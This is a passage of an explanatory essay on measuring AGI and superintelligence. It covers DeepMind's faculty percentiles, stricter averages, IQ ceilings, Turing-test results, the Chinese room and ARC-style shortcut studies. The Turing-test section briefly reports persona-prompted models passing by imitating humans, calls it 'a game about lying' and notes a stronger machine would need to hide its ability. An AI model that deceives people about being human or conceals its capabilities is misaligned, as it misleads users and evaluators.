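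Graders could therefore agree on what a current AI product did and still disagree on its memory score. Suppose an assistant saves transcripts and searches them to find the address its user mentioned that morning. A grader who looks only at the answer would award the points, but one who follows the paper's stated aim of finding out whether a system has the underlying ability that people have might not.

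### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that earlier efforts did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed alongside every faculty because speed depends partly on hardware.

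Their protocol has three stages. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty.

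The result is a profile of ten percentiles instead of one total. The profile could show, for example, that a system is in the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 5th for learning. Burnell and colleagues think a system below the median in any faculty will probably struggle with some real work, and one above the median in all ten will probably do well in many settings. The three profiles in their paper are of invented systems.

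Burnell and colleagues also treat memory differently from *A Definition of AGI*. They judge what a system accomplishes rather than how, and they test the whole product, including its built-in tools, so the assistant with the searchable transcripts would get credit for remembering. They admit that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of web searching if the system can look up the answers, and that a model seems cleverer when engineers improve its harness, the software around it that manages memory and tools. They want the people in the sample to have any tool the system can use.

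Half of the faculties lacked good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes, with results due on 1 June.

zxsimon's blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a winning entry in the executive functions track, a set of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. A small Claude model had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that starting the farm had been a mistake, then that it had to finish what it had started, and it kept building. In another game, based on battles between creatures,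 the open model Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking the alternatives, and by then the rules had reversed.

These are recognisable failures of flexibility, but the comparison with people rests on only five volunteers, who found the games easy. Even if a fifth of all adults would struggle with them, about a third of randomly chosen groups of five would include nobody who did (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). DeepMind's protocol needs a much larger sample to turn a model's result into a percentile.

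### One weak domain, three averages

DeepMind avoids a single total, but people who want to know whether a machine counts as AGI will usually ask for one. *A Definition of AGI* adds up the domain scores, which amounts to taking their arithmetic mean. Fourati objects that a machine can then make up for having no memory by being brilliant at mathematics, and proposes averages that are lower when the scores are uneven.

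Take a machine that scores 100 percent in nine domains and 10 percent in the tenth:

arithmetic mean = (9 × 100 + 10) ÷ 10 = 91

geometric mean = (100⁹ × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 79

harmonic mean = 10 ÷ (9/100 + 1/10) ≈ 53

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one low score pulls down the result. The harmonic mean works like average speed. A driver who covers nine equal stretches of road at 100 km/h and a tenth at 10 km/h averages only 53 km/h, because the slow stretch takes more time than the other nine together. All three averages belong to one family, defined by a parameter that runs from 1 (arithmetic) through 0 (geometric) to −1 (harmonic). Fourati's overall score is the average across that range, which is about 77 for this machine.

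Which average is right depends on how jobs use the abilities. If each job needed only one of the ten, the machine could do nine jobs in ten well, so 91 would be a fair summary. If every job used all ten in turn, the weak one would slow every job, as it does on the road. Most work is somewhere in between, and neither paper measures where.

Fourati bases the argument on people, in whom severe imbalance between abilities usually goes with impairment, and on engineered systems, whose weakest part often limits the whole. The best-known human case, Henry Molaison, supports this. After a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat epilepsy, he could form almost no new lasting memories. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average, yet he needed care for the rest of his life. *A Definition of AGI* likewise warns that a system could have a total score of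 90 percent on its test and still be crippled by amnesia, so it recommends reporting the full profile of scores.

Fourati's measure, applied to the published domain scores, puts GPT-4 at 7 percent and GPT-5 at 24 percent. (Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58 percent, a point above the total in the table.) But the stricter averages are very sensitive to scores near zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, however good the others are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's reported geometric mean of 16 percent would be zero without that substitution. A replacement a million times smaller would have reduced it to 4 percent.

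A small but real improvement can also change the geometric mean disproportionately. If GPT-5's memory score rose from zero to 1 percent, a difference graders can hardly detect, its geometric mean would jump from zero to 39 percent, while its arithmetic mean would barely move.

Dividing the domains more finely also changes the result. GPT-5 scored 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning because it did well at abilities such as deduction and planning, but it scored zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Fourati takes the geometric mean within that domain and gets 19 percent, or 5 percent if each narrow ability counts equally. Anyone who keeps subdividing will eventually find something that a system can't do at all, and the stricter averages will then fall sharply.

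Fourati supports these scores by pointing out that GPT-5's 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to its scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7 percent is close to its score on a different reasoning benchmark. This evidence is weak because it involves two models and a different benchmark for each, and percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit. Fourati's objection to letting an average hide a missing ability is stronger, and a reader can accept it without accepting 24 percent as the right number.

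### Above the top of the scale

The scores in *A Definition of AGI* can't exceed 100 percent, however anyone combines them. GPT-4 earned the full point for reading speed in 2023, and a model that read a thousand times faster would earn no more. A machine that could outthink every university on Earth would score 100 percent, the same as one that only just met the standard in all ten domains.

The researchers don't claim otherwise. They define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and attach no score to it.

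If DeepMind's percentiles put a machine in the top 1 percent for memory, attention, reasoning and seven other faculties, it would have a broader set of strengths than probably any single person in the sample, since hardly anyone ranks that high in all ten. But percentiles don't show how far ahead a machine is. Once it beats everyone in the sample, a larger lead leaves its percentile unchanged.

Beating everyone in the sample is also much easier than beating everyone alive. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 1,000 people will score about 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight billion will score more than 6 above it. A representative sample of 1,000 adults might not include one research mathematician. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and would want to further scrutinize a system that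 scored at the 99th percentile in everything.

IQ has the same limit, although people sometimes talk about a superintelligence with an IQ of 1,000. An IQ score is a rank. Test makers give the questions to a reference group, called the norm sample, and convert each result into a position on a normal curve:

IQ = 100 + 15 × standard deviations above the mean

Someone who outscores about 98 percent of people is 2 standard deviations above the mean and has an IQ of 130. The top person out of eight billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of about 195. A higher figure would describe a point on the mathematical curve that doesn't correspond to any rank among people.

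Real tests stop at much lower scores. The fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test, one of the most widely used, compares people with a sample of 2,200 Americans and has a maximum score of 160. A sample of that size would probably contain nobody at that level, so even the top of the scale depends on an assumption about how scores are distributed.

Raw test results don't have the ceiling that IQ scores have. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and a computer can repeat a million. An IQ score would hide this superiority. But a measure of general intelligence has to combine many such results, and psychologists know how to combine them only because they have studied how the results correlate in people.

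### Abilities that go together in people

A short test can measure something important when its scores correlate with other abilities. Repeating digits backwards is not a useful skill, but people who are good at it tend to reason well too, so a psychologist can learn something about a person's reasoning from a test that takes a few minutes. A machine's score on the same test may not indicate anything about its other abilities. GPT-4 earned full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. That combination would be astonishing in a person, but it isn't surprising in a language model, because the digits remain in the text it is processing.

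A test score has to mean the same thing in two populations before anyone can use it to compare them. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and check it in stages. They first check whether the same tests cluster together in both populations, then whether each test has the same loading, which is how much its score rises with the underlying ability. Finally, they check whether members of the two populations with equal ability get equal scores on each test. If this last check fails, a gap in scores could come from the test rather than a difference in ability. For instance, a vocabulary test in English would make French speakers look less intelligent than they are.

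These checks are difficult to run on machines because they require many test-takers, preferably unrelated ones, and many AI models are versions of one another or learned from much the same text. Testing a hundred variants of one model therefore provides much less information than testing a hundred people.

Some evidence suggests that abilities correlate in machines too. *A Definition of AGI* cites work by Ilić and Gignac (2024) and by Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the computation used in training. It also cites a paper by Jin and colleagues (2025) that connects the factor analysis of human abilities with the abilities of AI. If models that do well on one test also do well on most others, factor analysis will yield a general factor among them.

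But finding a general factor in both populations doesn't make it the same factor. Primary school children with bigger feet spell better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Training computation could similarly explain the correlations among models, since models with more of it would improve at many tasks together, even if the tasks had nothing else in common. Ilić and Gignac raise this doubt in their title by asking whether the correlations indicate general intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a system has picked up from its training. Even a strong general factor among models would satisfy at most the first of the three checks.

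A related worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Burnell and colleagues list several ways a test can fall short. Its questions may have leaked into the training data, so that a reasoning test measures recall, or a task may draw on abilities other than its target. They also warn that a model can give wildly different answers to the same question, so a single run may not represent what it can do. zxsimon adds that a score reflects the prompt as well as the ability, and wondered during the contest whether the models were trying their best.

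Decades of studies connect people's test results with later performance at school and work, so psychologists can justify even a test that looks artificial by showing that it predicts something that matters. zxsimon notes that little comparable evidence exists for language models, and concedes that the winning games don't meet this standard either. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still need to show how weakness in each faculty affects real tasks. Until they do, an employer can't tell from a high percentile for executive functions whether a model can run a project.

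### What a low score can still show

Defenders of these tests can accept most of this, because they mainly use the tests to find abilities that a system lacks. A test that can't measure ability above the human level can still show that a system falls below it, just as a driving test can't identify a racing champion but can rule out someone who is unable to brake.

The memory result is the best example. In 2025, a model with full marks in mathematics scored zero for storing anything new, which a list of its mathematical achievements would never have revealed. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named the same gap, continual learning, among the obstacles to AGI in February. He also described the intelligence of current models as "jagged", since a DeepMind model had won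 gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such models still made mistakes in elementary mathematics.

DeepMind has since built a test around those mistakes. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company released 544 simple, everyday prompts on 24 November to check whether models answer correctly every time rather than just once. DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that frontier models still fail.

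Answering every easy question correctly is a demanding standard. A model with a 99 percent chance of getting each prompt right would have less than half a percent chance of getting all 544 right. At 99.9 percent per prompt, the chance would be only 58 percent. People make careless mistakes too, so an imperfect score can't count as a gap between machines and people without a human baseline.

Whether a gap in ability refutes a claim of superintelligence depends on the definition. Under Good's definition, one real failure is enough, while Bostrom's might allow one weak domain out of ten. Memory would be hard to exempt, because so many long projects depend on it.

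Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Burnell and colleagues write that a system behind people in any of their faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. A low score shows such a gap only if the test measured the faculty and not some quirk of the format, such as a time limit that a slow connection makes impossible to meet. A grader would also have to decide whether a zero for memory still counted against a machine that had no lasting memory of its own but used a file of notes to run a year-long research programme better than any human team.

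## Does a machine have to reason as people do?

A machine that ran a research programme from a file of notes would get its results in a way no scientist does. On the performance view of intelligence, this doesn't matter, because only results count. On the process view, how a machine reaches its answers also matters, and a machine that gets them by a trick isn't intelligent, however many it gets right. If the process view is correct, no list of achievements can prove by itself that a machine is superintelligent.

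### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the performance view its best-known form. He began by asking whether machines can think. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the word "think", a Gallup poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. He therefore replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell. Since the interrogator can raise any subject, one narrow skill isn't enough.

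In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 students and 158 online participants. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the person, so guessing would produce a rate of 50 percent. They also ran fifteen-minute games with 205 new online participants, and Dolan (2026) reports those results in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

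| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with a persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 17% |

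The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It raised GPT-4.5's overall win rate from 36 to 73 percent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's lead over ELIZA was small enough to be due to chance. The model itself was the same in both cases, so the win rate does not measure its intelligence.

The interrogators rarely tried to measure intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. They most often cited message style or conversational flow to justify their verdicts, and some correctly identified the human because the person didn't know something that any AI would know. A machine far more capable than people would therefore have to hide its ability in order to pass. Jones, whom Dolan quotes, calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen says it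 increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

Anil Seth's criticism that the test measures human gullibility fits some of these results, since even ELIZA beat a real person in nearly a quarter of the five-minute games. But the interrogators caught ELIZA in the rest, and online participants did better against both ELIZA and LLaMa when they had fifteen minutes. A whole day of questions might expose every system in the table. Seth also told Live Science that typed text is "a very limited window" into intelligence, which more time wouldn't change.

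By the experiment's main criterion, a system passes if its win rate isn't significantly below 50 percent, which is easier to achieve in a small sample. Among online participants, GPT-4.5 without the persona passed with 32 wins in 76 games, because a shortfall of that size could be chance. The same win rate over twice as many games would have counted as a failure. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games, so its pass doesn't depend on the lenient criterion. Its score shows that it seemed more human to strangers than the people it beat did, but not that it was more intelligent than they were.

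### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) treat Turing's test as the lowest of three tiers of evidence. Erika Johnson, who summarized the comment for their university, UC San Diego, writes that the expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best language models have reached the lower two tiers and so have general intelligence in the sense that individual people do.

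They argue mainly by asking whether each supposed defect of the models would disqualify a person. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and biases. The models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. No person has mastered every subject, so a model doesn't have to. They also deny that a general intelligence has to work like a human brain.

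This method answers individual objections well, but a model might combine several defects that no person has together, and excusing each one doesn't excuse the combination. Even a single defect can leave someone generally intelligent but unable to do a particular job. By this reasoning, amnesia doesn't disqualify a model, because Henry Molaison had an above-average IQ despite his, but he couldn't have run a laboratory.

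*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because AGI now has its own definitions. Someone could accept that a model is intelligent in the way an ordinary person is and still deny that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

Sceptics tend to change the criteria for intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical as soon as a machine acquires it. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some of this is surely vanity, but there was also a good reason to think less of chess as a test. People had taken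 skill at chess as a sign of wider ability because strong human players can usually do much else. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, could only play chess. A sceptic who revises a criterion for this reason should say in advance what would count next time.

The answer can have financial consequences. An October 2025 agreement lets Microsoft be the first to use OpenAI's technology in its products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts must verify that declaration. Panel members who look only at results could approve a model that members who care about how it reasons would reject.

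### A lookup table, a Chinese room and an octopus

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a given length. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. It would talk as well as its programmers do, but Block argued that the only intelligence it showed would be theirs.

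Nobody could build Block's machine, which finds its replies in a table of stored conversations. If a short chat runs to 80 words, with ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10⁸⁰ possible chats, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this, and argued only that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. For real machines, though, the size of the table supports the performance view. A machine that converses well for hours on any subject can't be retrieving stored conversations, so it must be using a method that needs far less storage.

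Some small lookup tables are superhuman. Chess programmers have computed the best move in every position with up to seven pieces on the board, working backwards from the final positions. A program that looks up these moves plays such endings better than any grandmaster, without reasoning. But it is too narrow to count as a superintelligence, even on the performance view.

John Searle argued in 1980, with a thought experiment called the Chinese room, that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. The usual reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he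 could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

*Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of research comparing brains with artificial neural networks, concludes from Searle's Chinese room argument that Turing's test observes behaviour and doesn't measure understanding or consciousness. The argument may well show this, but it assumes from the start that the room performs perfectly, so it can't give a reason to expect a machine without understanding to perform worse. If the room answered chemistry questions better than every chemist, its answers would be just as useful to a drug company whether or not anything in the room understood them.

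In 2020, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning, which they defined as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument predicts that such a system would fail at some tasks. In their example, an octopus taps the undersea cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

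Current chatbots can give advice about sticks and bears. This counts against a strong version of the prediction, but not decisively, because their training text includes much practical advice and the islanders' messages did not. Developers also now train many models on images and on tasks with checkable answers, so these models learn from more than the form of language. Bender and others later called language models "stochastic parrots". Johnson summarises that objection as the claim that models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Researchers can test that claim if they can find problems that are new to the model.

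Melanie Mitchell objects that a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine. When people do well on such a test, the score usually reflects the ability its designers had in mind. A machine might get the same score by relying on some regularity in the questions that no person would notice or use. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, and Mitchell's research group has tried to find out how often machines score well this way.

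### Changing what shouldn't matter

One way to detect a shortcut is to change a problem's appearance without changing its solution. A solver that understands the problem should do about as well as before.

Letter-string analogies were an early case. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? In 2023 researchers found that GPT-3 matched people on such problems. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that when other researchers varied the problems, both GPT-3 and the newer GPT-4 did worse on variations that hadn't troubled people. Both models are now obsolete, so these results don't describe current ones.

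Beger and colleagues, who include Mitchell, ran a similar check on a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They used ARC puzzles, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. The researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which left the logic of every puzzle unchanged. In two runs on the original ARC set, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 and 81 percent to 63 and 67 percent. On a harder set, it fell from about 23 percent to about 15 percent.

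They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the digits because it was trained on puzzles in that format. This is plausible, but a row of punctuation marks may also be harder for a model to process, much as faint print slows a human reader. Testing other unfamiliar formats would help to separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2's score fell by less than a fifth from its level on the original set, so familiarity with the digits can explain only a small part of its success there.

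### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers can also keep a puzzle's rules and make it longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, did this with four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work:

fewest moves = 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of disks

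Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long working. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. The researchers took this collapse as a sign of a fundamental limit. They also reported that models wrote less working near the collapse, although they had room for more.

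*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised several objections within days. One is that the longest answers may not fit within a model's output limit. If a model needs about ten fragments of text per move and can write 64,000 in all, it has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. A failure at 13 disks would then show nothing about reasoning. The *Comment* suggests that models have some awareness of such limits, which might explain why they stopped early. But ten disks take only 1,023 moves, so lack of room can't easily explain failures on towers of that size or smaller.

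Some versions of one puzzle also had no solution. In it, pairs of characters have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, nobody can do it, yet the scoring counted each of these attempts as a failure. This objection is correct, but it affects only that puzzle.

The *Comment* also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A short rule generates every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a long solution requires patience more than insight. Accuracy can also collapse just because small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would finish seven disks, or 127 moves, in 28 percent of attempts. It would finish ten disks, or 1,023 moves, about once in 30,000 attempts. Many people would also make a mistake writing out that many moves.

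The *Comment* proposes accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves. That would separate knowing the method from carrying it out. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce one from memory. A puzzle with newly invented rules would be a better test.

*The Illusion of Thinking* showed that reasoning models from the first half of 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, a weakness that would matter to an employer. It didn't show that the models weren't reasoning, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed can't be used to predict where later models will fail.

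### Right answers from the wrong rule

Beger and colleagues examined the reasoning more directly by asking models to state the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle tests a simple idea such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes the first trials, in which people scored 91 percent and GPT-4 scored 25 percent. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 was scoring 77 percent in its best setting, compared with 73 percent for people when only their first attempt counts.

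The researchers sorted the stated rules into those that used the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule: find the rarest values, sort them in ascending order and take the second smallest. This rule correctly picks 5 from a row coded 3, 5, 7, but it would also pick 5 from 5, 3, 7, where the middle colour is 3.

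The table gives results for three models that could also write and run code. When the models received digits, a substantial share of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. When they received pictures, they found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

| Model | Correct answers, digits | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct answers, pictures | Intended rule, pictures |
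|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% | 7% | 14% |

People, who saw pictures, gave an unintended or wrong rule with only about 7 percent of their correct answers. On answers alone, o3 beats people by 76 percent to 73, but if an answer counts only when the intended rule accompanies it, o3 falls to about 55 percent and people to about 68.

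That reversal is uncertain. The researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19 percent of the human answers, because people had written something unclear or nothing useful. If all of those people had used shortcuts, the human figure would drop to 54 percent, level with o3. That is an extreme assumption, but the true gap could be much smaller than 13 points. Nobody has tested whether people would also use numerical shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours. Beger and colleagues answer that they are challenging others who infer human-like abstraction from high scores on the digit version, and their results do undermine that inference.

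The rule a model states might also not be the one that produced its answer. The model's grid agreed with its rule in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the rule came first. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times on only a little over half the puzzles. A model that takes a shortcut on one attempt may therefore still have the intended idea.

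The picture results are the best evidence that process tests can raise our estimate of a machine's ability as well as lower it. Gemini found the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. Its low score came partly from trouble reading and drawing grids, and a test of answers alone would have missed the rules it found.

In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues extended this work to newer models in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same ideas, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. A model that relies on a coincidence in the examples might get one grid right but is unlikely to get all ten. They tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so their results don't cover the strongest commercial systems.

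The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. It would have solved all ten in about 63 percent of puzzles if it had either the full rule or no rule for each puzzle, and in about 1 percent if it had an independent 63 percent chance of solving each grid. The actual result suggests that the model had a reliable rule for some puzzles, but for many others had only part of the rule or applied it unreliably.

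Mondorf and colleagues report no human baseline for the new puzzles, and people might not be perfectly consistent either. Someone who solved 95 percent of the grids, with mistakes scattered at random, would get all ten grids right in about 60 percent of puzzles.

They also trained a tiny model, with 18 million parameters compared with Qwen's 27 billion, on the puzzles' own examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2 percent of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58 percent, more than any of the large models did with three. Some inconsistency may therefore come from having too few examples rather than from an inability to represent the rule.

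Mondorf and colleagues then looked for signs of abstraction inside Qwen, without relying on its explanations. A neural network represents each puzzle as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure how similar two puzzles' lists are. They repeatedly compared one puzzle's list with those of two others, one requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and one requiring a different operation. At the layer where the pattern was clearest, the list for the same-operation puzzle was closer 73 percent of the time, against 50 percent for chance. The figure was still 72 percent when they compared only puzzles that looked alike.

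The model therefore seems to represent what kind of change a puzzle requires, not only how the grids look. But its groupings followed operations more closely than the ideas people had built the test around, such as "inside and outside". Mondorf and colleagues also caution that they have found only a correlation. To show that Qwen uses these groupings, someone would have to alter the numbers and see whether its answers changed in the expected way.

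In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) test the same rule in five ways. The usual test requires only the output grid, but someone who understands a rule can normally also define it and recognise a pair of grids that breaks it. Success at one of these tasks and failure at another would expose a gap that accuracy on output grids would hide. They also check how much of any apparent inconsistency is due to chance, since a solver with a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59 percent of the time.

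### Human-like reasoning and good reasoning

All these researchers judge machines against an intended rule that people find natural. That suits a test of human-like abstraction, but people sometimes reason badly. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student. About 85 percent of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A machine that reasoned just as people do would make the same mistake.

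Reasoning can also be good without being human-like. Beger and colleagues accept that an unfamiliar method may be an advantage in science, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. They object to Claude's rule about the second smallest value because the digits were arbitrary labels for colours, so the rule would fail if someone relabelled them. A strange rule that still worked after any relabelling would be as good as the intended one.

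A machine doesn't have to reason as people do to count as superintelligent. Suppose a visitor from another planet cured diseases, proved theorems and ran companies better than any person or team, by methods that no human could follow. A definition that excluded the visitor for not thinking as we do would describe human-like thinking instead of superior intelligence. It would also be useless to anyone worried about such a visitor, since the visitor's power wouldn't depend on how it thought. Good, Bostrom and the others are right to set no condition on method in their definitions.

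But those definitions cover all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks, and nobody can test a machine on all of them. Anyone who calls a machine superintelligent is therefore extrapolating from the tasks people have tried to the far larger number they haven't. Evidence of how the machine reached its answers helps us judge that extrapolation. If two machines have the same score, but one relied on quirks of the test and the other used rules that hold generally, the second is more likely to succeed on other tasks. The same kind of evidence can also show that a machine's score is unfairly low, as it did for Gemini with pictures.

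Testing a machine on more new problems can often provide the same information as studying how it reaches its answers, and more directly. Evidence about how it works is most valuable where new trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, as in medicine or the control of a power grid. A hospital can't try a diagnostic system on every future patient before using it, but it can check whether the system's past successes depended on something that will change, such as the make of the hospital's scanner.

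This kind of checking gets harder as machines improve. Beger and colleagues could classify rules because ConceptARC's designers had written down the correct ones, and even then pairs of annotators agreed on only 85 percent of a sample. If a machine solved a problem that no human expert had solved, annotators would have no intended rule to compare with the machine's. They might not be able to tell a shortcut from a discovery until the method failed on a new case.

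## What do tests of learning unfamiliar tasks show?

An examiner can see how much practice a machine needs to learn something new, even without being able to follow its reasoning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. The paper also introduced the first puzzles of the ARC test. When the newest version of the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored half a percent, and by September a model had scored 99.9 percent.

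### Why skill alone isn't enough

Chollet objected to judging intelligence by skill because a developer can make a program more skilled by training it on more data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, played about 29 million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. The program plays better than any professional, but it learned far less from each game. Programmers can also make a program more skilled by writing their own knowledge into it, as they did with early chess programs.

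Chollet's formula therefore divides what a system had to work out by what it was given:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is high when a task's situations differ greatly from those the system practised on. Prior knowledge is the useful information the system had before training, and experience is the useful information it took in during training. If two systems do the same task equally well, but one needed a tenth as much information as the other, it scores ten times higher. The full formula also gives more weight to more valuable tasks and averages over different courses of training.

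Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given result, and no general method can find that length. The ARC tests are designed to keep the denominator small and roughly equal for everyone. They assume only "core knowledge" that people acquire in early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another, and provide little to practise on.

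*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. This matters for superintelligence because Good, Bostrom and the others defined superintelligence by performance. A machine that outperformed every scientist after reading a million times as much as any of them could satisfy their definitions and still score poorly on Chollet's measure of learning efficiency. His measure is more relevant to problems for which no data is available.

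### From coloured grids to games without instructions

One of the public puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows several pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair is three-by-three, with some cells coloured and the rest black, and the second is nine-by-nine. The large grid replaces each coloured cell of the small grid with a copy of the entire small pattern, and each black cell with an empty block. For example, a small grid with only its corners coloured would become four copies of itself, one in each corner of the large grid.

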